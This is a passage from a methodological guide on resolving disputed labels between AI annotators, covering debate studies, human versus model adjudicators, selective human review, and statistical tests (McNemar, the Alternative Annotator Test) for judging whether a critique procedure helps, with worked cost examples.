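| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) |
| Rahman and colleagues, one adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Carro and colleagues, one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

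Debate's advantage over a single adviser came from people keeping more of their right answers. It did not correct a larger share of wrong answers in either study. Judges who heard only one side often gave up a right answer when the adviser argued against it, while judges in a debate also heard someone defend it. A project that shows a reviewer one model's rationale should therefore show the other model's too.

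A single adviser also made people more confident without making them more accurate. In the study by Carro and colleagues, average confidence rose from 57.4% to 73.4% after consultancy, while accuracy fell slightly. After debate, confidence rose less, from 58.2% to 67.9%, and accuracy improved.

Debate would probably help an expert less than it helped these judges, who were not experts and started with many more wrong answers to correct. Suppose an expert is right on 72% of contested items. If they corrected wrong answers and abandoned right ones at the rates in Rahman and colleagues' debates, their accuracy on those items would rise to about 74%, or to about 75% at the rates from Carro and colleagues. In both cases, overall accuracy in the running example would improve by 0.3 percentage points or less. A debate may be more useful when the reviewer is unsure. Judges in the COVID-19 study who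 began with low confidence corrected 61.5% of their wrong answers after a debate, compared with 33.3% for those who began with high confidence.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether discussion makes people more accurate. After reading a debate, groups of two to four people discussed the question for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. The groups didn't have to reach a consensus, but the result gives little reason to expect reviewers to judge hard items more accurately by discussing them than by voting separately.

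### How people compare with models as adjudicators

A fair test would give the same contested items to human and model adjudicators and score both against labels that neither produced. No such study has turned up, though a few come close.

In the study by Li and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.1 and the human reviewer gave the same judgment on 83.5% of JudgeBench items but only 58.0% of RewardBench items. The model and the human therefore seem more interchangeable when a dispute has a checkable answer than when it depends on preference. However, these figures don't show which of the two was right more often.

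Carro and colleagues had models judge debates on the same topics as their human participants. GPT-5.2 scored 84.8% before the debate and 90.4% after it, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%. Both finished far above the human judges' 57.6%. But the human judges weren't experts, many of the facts were probably in the models' training data, and the debaters were instructed to disagree. The comparison suggests that an untrained reviewer is a poor choice for factual disputes that a strong model can check. It provides little evidence about how an expert who knows the codebook would perform.

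Bassett and colleagues compared people and models at scoring diagnoses. For diagnostic accuracy, the three scoring models' combined ratings had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the specialists' ratings, compared with 0.40 for a second human panel. The gap was small on weighted kappa, at 0.44 for the models and 0.41 for the panel. The second panel rated only 30 diagnoses, and neither it nor the models saw the patients' records. Still, a second group of people doesn't necessarily reproduce the first group's judgments better than models do.

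A person probably shares fewer errors with the two annotators than a third model would, because people haven't learned from the same training data in the same way. In the earlier example, a third model that shared many errors with the annotators was right on only 57% of contested items. But people and models also find some of the same texts difficult. In the studies where human coders agreed reasonably well, Nakamura and colleagues found that models' agreement with a human coder averaged about 0.89 on clear texts and 0.66 on texts that divided the other coders.

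Human judges cost far more than models. Bassett and colleagues estimate that a panel of two doctors costs between $2 and $40 per case, depending mainly on local salaries, while Grok 4.1 diagnosed a case for about one cent. If a human judgment on a simpler label takes two minutes, one expert would need about 47 hours for the 1,400 contested items, and the version with a third expert on call would take 112 hours. At the prices Li and colleagues report, GPT-6 Astra could judge all 1,400 for about $17.

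The best argument for using people is that somebody has to decide what the codebook means. A model would have to guess whether a "What next?" in the middle of a sequence of steps counts as Scaffolding, but the person responsible for the project can decide that it does and make that the rule. The team at Duolingo decided that "This is a vegetarian restaurant" would no longer count as evidence that the speaker is vegetarian, and wrote rules for statements about the past, such as having been a vegetarian ten years ago.

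Such decisions can affect far more than the disputed items. When Gao and colleagues compared old and new labels for the speaker's gender, agreement (kappa) was above 0.9 in Japanese and Italian but below 0.1 in English and Chinese. They had deliberately sampled many disputed texts, so the figures don't describe the whole collection. But a new rule can overturn labels that nobody had questioned, so a project has to apply it to earlier items too, including those on which the annotators agreed.

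This authority has limits. A crowd worker who labels "What next?" as Prompting only adds another reading, because the worker doesn't decide what the project is measuring. And a panel of doctors, however senior, can't make a diagnosis correct by agreeing on it, because which disease the patient has doesn't depend on what they decide.

### Sending people only some of the items

Having people review only the contested items already cuts their work by 86% in the running example. A project can also use confidence to choose which items people review, much as a cheap model can pass cases it is unsure about to a stronger one.

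Tavakoli and Zamani (2025) tested this in *Reliable Annotations with Less Effort*. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, Command R+ and Mistral 7B rated the clarifying questions that a search engine might ask after a vague query. The majority label stood if the models' stated confidence was high on average and similar across models. Otherwise, the item went to a person. The researchers chose the cut-offs separately for each task, using a labelled sample of 10% of the data.

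This reduced human effort by 45% on preference rating and by 24–30% on the other four tasks, so people would still have reviewed between 55% and 76% of the items. The procedure also measures disagreement oddly, by comparing the models' confidence and ignoring whether their labels match. Models that gave different ratings, each with 95% confidence, would not trigger a review.

The quality of the final labels is harder to judge because no new human review took place. Tavakoli and Zamani replaced each flagged label with the existing crowd label, which was also the reference, so every flagged item counted as right. On the preference task, 239 of the 1,034 final ratings still differed from the reference. All 239 must be among the roughly 465 ratings that weren't flagged, so about half of those didn't match the crowd's. Some were off by only one point on a five-point scale. The filter still selected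 better labels than average, since GPT-4o alone matched just 35% of all the ratings. But a team that relied on the overall score wouldn't see how weak the unreviewed labels were.

In *ACT as Human* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o labels images and texts, and a critic model estimates the probability that each label is wrong. People review the labels with the highest estimates, up to a fixed budget. The best critic was usually a different model, although GPT-4o did nearly as well on most datasets when it checked its own labels. Asking the critic to reason step by step helped more consistently than asking the annotator to do so.

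Lin and colleagues then trained smaller models on the resulting labels, with a method that corrects for the selective review. On most datasets, these models came within 2% of the accuracy they reached with fully human labels, and the cost of human labelling fell by up to 90%. The calculation assumes that human labels are correct, which is more reasonable for recognising a cat than for judging irony. Self-critique is also safer here than in the earlier sections, because it is used to choose which labels a person checks. If the model doubts a correct label and the person confirms it, only some of that person's time is lost.

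A critic can also flag items on which the two annotators agree. In the running example, they agree on the wrong label for 800 items. But human review of agreed items can easily add more errors than it removes, because only about 9% of the agreed labels are wrong. A random sample of 500 would contain about 47 errors. A reviewer who is right 90% of the time would correct about 42 of them and wrongly change about 45 of the 453 right labels. If a critic could find 500 agreed items of which 30% were wrong, the same reviewer would correct 135 labels and wrongly change 35. Without a critic that good, it is safer to change an agreed label only when a second person, working separately, also rejects it.

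## Testing an adjudication procedure on a labelled sample

Repair and break rates vary so much between models, prompts and tasks that a project can't borrow them from someone else's experiment. It has to measure them on its own contested items, which takes four steps:

1. Settle the codebook and the prompts, then draw contested items at random from the full list. Rates from a hand-picked set of interesting disputes would hold only for interesting disputes.
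2. Have people label the sample from the item, its context and the codebook, without seeing any model's label or rationale. Two people working separately, with a third for the items on which they differ, can set the reference labels.
3. Run the procedure exactly as it will run on the remaining items, and save each label from before and after.
4. Compare both labels with the reference label, and count repairs and breaks separately for each class. A change from one wrong label to another counts as neither.

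Suppose the project in the running example samples 300 of its 1,400 contested items, each with two possible labels. One annotator is right on 150 of them before it critiques its labels. The critique corrects 36 wrong labels but changes 24 right ones to wrong, so the annotator is now right on 162, and its accuracy on the sample rises from 50% to 54%.

### Reference labels that a model has influenced

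People who see a model's labels tend to adopt them, so testing the model against their labels makes it look more accurate than it is. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 crowd workers label quotes from community conversations. Five people labelled each quote, and the majority label was used. On a set about health and vaccination, GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against labels from people who had worked without its suggestions, while the same output scored 0.79 against labels from people who had seen them.

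High agreement among human annotators doesn't show that they judged independently, because they may all have followed the same model suggestions. The share of GPT-4's suggested labels that all five annotators chose rose from 8% when they worked alone to 38% when the interface highlighted the suggestions in advance. Experts seem to be influenced too. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators' agreement with a model's topic labels rose from 43.9% to 71.5% once they saw its suggestions.

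Some of those suggestions were probably good. At Duolingo, Gao and colleagues found that a model caught examples that people had overlooked, such as the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!" But a second person working alone can also catch omissions, without tying the reference standard to a model under test. Medical researchers call this problem incorporation bias. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, note that leaving the new test out of the reference standard avoids it.

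Tuning a prompt on the test sample also inflates its measured agreement with the labels. In *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026), two chemistry experts coded 166 utterances, and the team refined a model's prompt until its labels agreed closely with theirs. The team then reported average kappas of about 0.8 for the final prompt on those same utterances. Testing it on new utterances would have given a fairer figure. An adjudication project should write its critique prompt using one set of contested items and test it on another.

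### Baselines and controls

The critique has to beat the cheaper things the project could do with the same 300 items.

A coin flip would get 150 right on average, and anything from 133 to 167 would be unsurprising. The critique's 162 falls inside that range.

Always keeping the better annotator's label also gets 150 right here, because the two annotators are equally good. If the first had started with 135 right labels, the second would have had 165. The same 36 repairs and 24 breaks would then bring the first to only 147, and the project would do better to use the second annotator's labels without the critique. The project should decide which annotator is better on separate items, since deciding on the test sample overstates this baseline's accuracy.

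One extra independent label produces a majority. In the earlier example, even a third model that shared many errors with the first two was right on 57% of contested items. At that rate, it would be right on 171 of 300.

The last baseline is a plain second request, in which the same model labels the item again without a critique and without seeing its old label. If this gets 160 right, the critique has added almost nothing. The plain request should include any rule that the critique prompt adds. Otherwise any gain from the rule will look like a gain from the critique.

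Beating the baselines shows that a procedure works, but not why. Three controls help with that, as long as the project changes one thing at a time:

- **Irrelevant rationale.** Keep the rival label but replace its rationale with one of similar length written for another item, much as Bertalanič and Fortuna did in their debates. If the repair and break rates stay the same, the annotator is responding to the label or the challenge and not to the reasons.
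- **Swapped order.** Run each side-by-side comparison both ways round and report how many verdicts change.
- **Hidden identity.** Run the procedure with and without the annotators' names. For their human reviewer, Ahtisham and colleagues called the two coders "Rater 1" and "Rater 2" and randomised the names afresh for every utterance, so the reviewer couldn't learn which was the model.

### Whether the gain could be chance

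McNemar's test is the usual way to compare two sets of right and wrong answers to the same items. It uses only the items that went from wrong to right or from right to wrong. If the critique had no real effect on accuracy, each of those would be equally likely to be a repair or a break, like a coin flip. The statistic is

χ² = (repairs − breaks)² / (repairs + breaks) = (36 − 24)² / 60 = 2.4

which gives a p-value of about 0.12. A useless critique would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in eight, so the project hasn't established a gain. With 60 changes, the split would have to be 38 to 22 to fall below the usual 0.05. A 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy runs from a loss of one percentage point to a gain of nine.

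Different versions of the test can give different results near the threshold. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared five of them in 9,595 scenarios. The exact version, which textbooks recommend for small samples, was too conservative and missed real effects. They prefer the "mid-p" version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact two-sided p-value. Its false-alarm rate never exceeded the stated 5% in their scenarios. For a split of 36 against 24, the exact p-value is 0.155 and the mid-p value is 0.124.

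A lopsided split needs far fewer changes to reach statistical significance. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with eight fixes and one break among 20 items, where the exact p-value is 0.039.

To plan a sample, the project has to guess the split in advance. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) points to a formula that Connor published in 1987. For *m* changed items and a true difference *d* between the shares of repairs and breaks among them, it becomes

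*m* = (1.96 + 0.84 × √(1 − *d*²))² / *d*²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect. With 36 repairs and 24 breaks, repairs are 60% of the changes and breaks are 40%, so *d* is 0.2 and *m* is about 194. The critique changed the correctness of one item in five, so the project needs about 970 contested items to get 194 changes. With only 300 items, the test would detect a true 60–40 split about a third of the time.

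*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives the smallest gain that a sample can detect with 80% power as roughly 2.8 × √(*share changed* / *number of items*), which is 7.2 percentage points for the 300 contested items. The test can still detect smaller gains, but it will miss them more often. For the same net gain, a procedure that changes fewer labels is easier to evaluate because the estimate is less noisy.

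Mistakes in the reference labels increase the number of items needed. If a random 10% of the labels are wrong, some repairs are counted as breaks and vice versa, so a true split of 60–40 appears as 58–42. The project then needs about 305 changed items, which requires more than 1,500 contested ones, and the running example has only 1,400.

### Auditing the items on which the annotators agree

The 300 reference labels provide no information about the 8,600 items on which the annotators agree. Assuming that all of those items are labelled correctly gives an accuracy after the critique of 86% + 14% × 0.54, or 93.6%. The true figure is 85.6%, because the annotators agree on the wrong label for 800 items.

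Medical researchers call this shortcut discrepancy analysis. They compare a new test with an imperfect reference test and use a third test only on patients for whom the first two differ. In a review, Umemneku Chikere and colleagues report that methodologists generally advise against it because the estimates are biased. Modified versions also retest some of the patients on whom the two tests agree, but according to the review, more research is needed on whether this removes enough of the bias.

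For annotation, a random sample of perhaps 200 items on which the AI annotators agree is probably enough. The project should mix these with the contested items so that the people labelling them can't tell which are in dispute. If 19 of the 200 are wrong, the estimated error rate among agreed items is 9.5%, give or take four points. The project can then estimate overall accuracy by weighting the results by each group's share of the dataset, 86% for agreed items and 14% for contested ones. This estimate still depends on the human labels being correct. The audit also corrects only the shared errors in the sample, so those in the rest of the dataset remain.

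### When accuracy holds but the labels shift

Counting by class can show a problem that the totals hide. The critique's 36 repairs and 24 breaks might divide like this:

| Reference label | Items | Right before | Repaired | Broken | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 150 | 75 | 32 | 2 | 105 |
| Scaffolding | 150 | 75 | 4 | 22 | 57 |
| Total | 300 | 150 | 36 | 24 | 162 |

The critique mostly pushed labels towards Prompting. It raised the number of items with that label from 150, which is also the correct number, to 198. McNemar's test finds a strong effect in both rows (p < 0.001 for each), but the effects run in opposite directions and nearly cancel in the total. *Instability Floors* (2026), on fairness audits of clinical AI agents, used simulations to confirm that the test can miss a strong effect whose direction alternates between cases.

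The project can't solve this by critiquing only the items whose true label is Prompting, because it doesn't know which those are outside the sample. Rejecting every switch to Prompting would lose 32 of the 36 repairs.

A shift like this can create a false finding. Suppose the project compares new tutors with experienced ones, and 20% of the new tutors' utterances are contested but only 10% of the experienced tutors'. The critique raises the share of Prompting among contested items by 16 points, which adds 3.2 points to the new tutors' overall share and 1.6 to the experienced tutors'. New tutors would appear to prompt more even if both groups taught in the same way. Labelling errors can bias later analysis even when accuracy is above 90% (*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, 2026). Ignoring errors, whether systematic or random, can also make real relationships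 look weaker (*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, 2026).

Model influence on human labels can have the same result. In the study by Schroeder and colleagues, people working alone found only four quotes in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, making this the rarest personal motivation in the codebook. People who had seen GPT-4's suggestions found 19, which tied this motivation for second most common.

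The human-labelled sample can help correct such results. Design-based supervised learning, which Egami and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses human labels on a random sample to adjust an estimate based on model labels for the whole dataset. Baumann and colleagues explain that it works however biased the model labels are, provided that every item had a known, non-zero chance of entering the human sample. A project that has people label only contested items doesn't meet that condition, which is another reason to audit the agreed ones. Replacing model labels with human ones where they exist isn't enough, because the errors in the other labels remain. The corrections mainly prevent false findings and may still miss real ones. Storing the model's probability for every label, not just its top choice, can make the corrected estimates more precise, according to *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026).

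### Testing whether a model can replace a human adjudicator

If a project already pays people to settle contested items, it may want to know whether a model could do their job. The Alternative Annotator Test, which Calderon and colleagues proposed in 2025, was designed for ordinary annotation but adapts easily. It works like this:

1. At least three people and the model label the same 50 to 100 randomly chosen items.
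2. The researchers set one person aside. For each item, they score the model by the share of the remaining people who gave the same label, and score the person set aside in the same way.
3. They calculate the share of items on which the model scored at least as well as that person, and the share on which the person scored at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
4. A paired t-test checks whether the model's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance, ε, for the model's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
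5. The researchers repeat this for each person and adjust the p-values, because several tests give more chances of a false positive.
6. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

Suppose three people label "What next?" as Prompting, Prompting and Scaffolding, and a model labels it Prompting. When the third person is set aside, the model matches both of the others and the third person matches neither, so the model does better. When the first person is set aside, the model and that person each match one of the other two, so they tie.

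The choice of ε can determine the result. Suppose that on 100 items, the model does better than a given person on 14, worse on 18 and equally well on 68. The model then does at least as well as the person on 82% of items, and the person does at least as well as the model on 86%. With an ε of 0.2 the model wins (p ≈ 0.003), but with 0.1 it doesn't (p ≈ 0.15). In the 2025 experiments, which used models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, nearly all models passed on nearly all datasets when ε was above 0.3, and nearly all failed when it was below 0.05. A project team should therefore fix ε before seeing any results.

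*LEXAM* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) applied the strictest version of the test, with an ε of zero, to the grading of law exam answers. Three legal experts scored 50 answers from 0 to 10. The model grade for each answer was the lowest of the scores from GPT-4o, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3. Each comparison set aside one expert and checked whether that expert's score or the model grade was closer to the average of the other two experts' scores. The model grade was closer on 36, 34 and 37 of the 50 answers, and won all three comparisons.

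The test sample should contain only contested items, since a model could pass on a general sample by doing well on easy ones. The model follows the full procedure, such as side-by-side judging in both orders, while at least three human adjudicators label the same items without seeing the competing labels. People will probably agree less on these items, and Calderon and colleagues recommend a smaller ε when agreement is low. With an ε of 0.1, models that passed typically needed 100 to 150 items. If the project trusts one expert's judgment above the rest, it can instead measure how often the model and the other people match that expert.

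Uneven classes can make the test too easy to pass. In one of the 2025 datasets, people gave 89% of summaries the top score for consistency, so a model that always gave the top score would have passed. Calderon and colleagues correct for this by giving more weight to items from rare classes. Passing shows only that the model represents the group about as well as one of its members does. Always predicting the majority's label gives the best possible score, so a model can pass while sharing the majority's mistakes.

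### Cost per additional correct label

The cost of a procedure is easiest to judge per label gained:

cost per additional correct label = total cost / (repairs − breaks)

Li and colleagues reported a price of about $12 per thousand judgments for GPT-6 Astra, at which critiquing 300 items costs $3.60. The net gain is 12 correct labels, or 30 cents per label. The gain is so uncertain that the true cost could be as low as 13 cents per label, or the critique could be adding no correct labels.

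An expert who is right on 72% of contested items, takes two minutes per judgment and earns an assumed wage of $30 an hour costs about $4.50 per additional correct label. But the expert would add about 310 correct labels across the 1,400 contested items, and the critique only about 56. Using the expert instead of the critique would therefore give about 250 more correct labels for roughly $1,400, or about $5.50 each. Whether that is worth paying depends on how much damage a wrong label does.

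Labelling 970 contested items for the test would take one person about 32 hours, and settling all 1,400 would take about 47. For a single dataset of this size, it makes little sense to take 32 hours to confirm a four-point gain when another 15 would settle every item. The test is more worthwhile if the project will use the procedure on much more data, or if a small pilot suggests a larger effect.

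| Result on the labelled sample | Action it supports |
|---|---|
| Repairs clearly exceed breaks, and the procedure beats all four baselines | Use it on the remaining contested items |
| Repairs exceed breaks, but chance could explain it | Label more items if the data to come justify the cost; otherwise use the best baseline |
| A plain second request does as well | Drop the critique |
| An irrelevant rationale works as well as the rival's | Stop paying for rationales or discussion |
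| Many verdicts change when the order is swapped | Leave those items contested and send them to a person |
| One class gains at another's expense | Check the codebook's boundary between them, and correct later estimates with human labels |
| The audit finds many errors among agreed items | Improve the codebook or change an annotator before spending more on adjudication |
| The model passes the Alternative Annotator Test on contested items | Let it replace a human adjudicator on similar items, with occasional human checks |
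| An additional correct label costs more than an error does | Keep the better annotator's label and record the item as contested |
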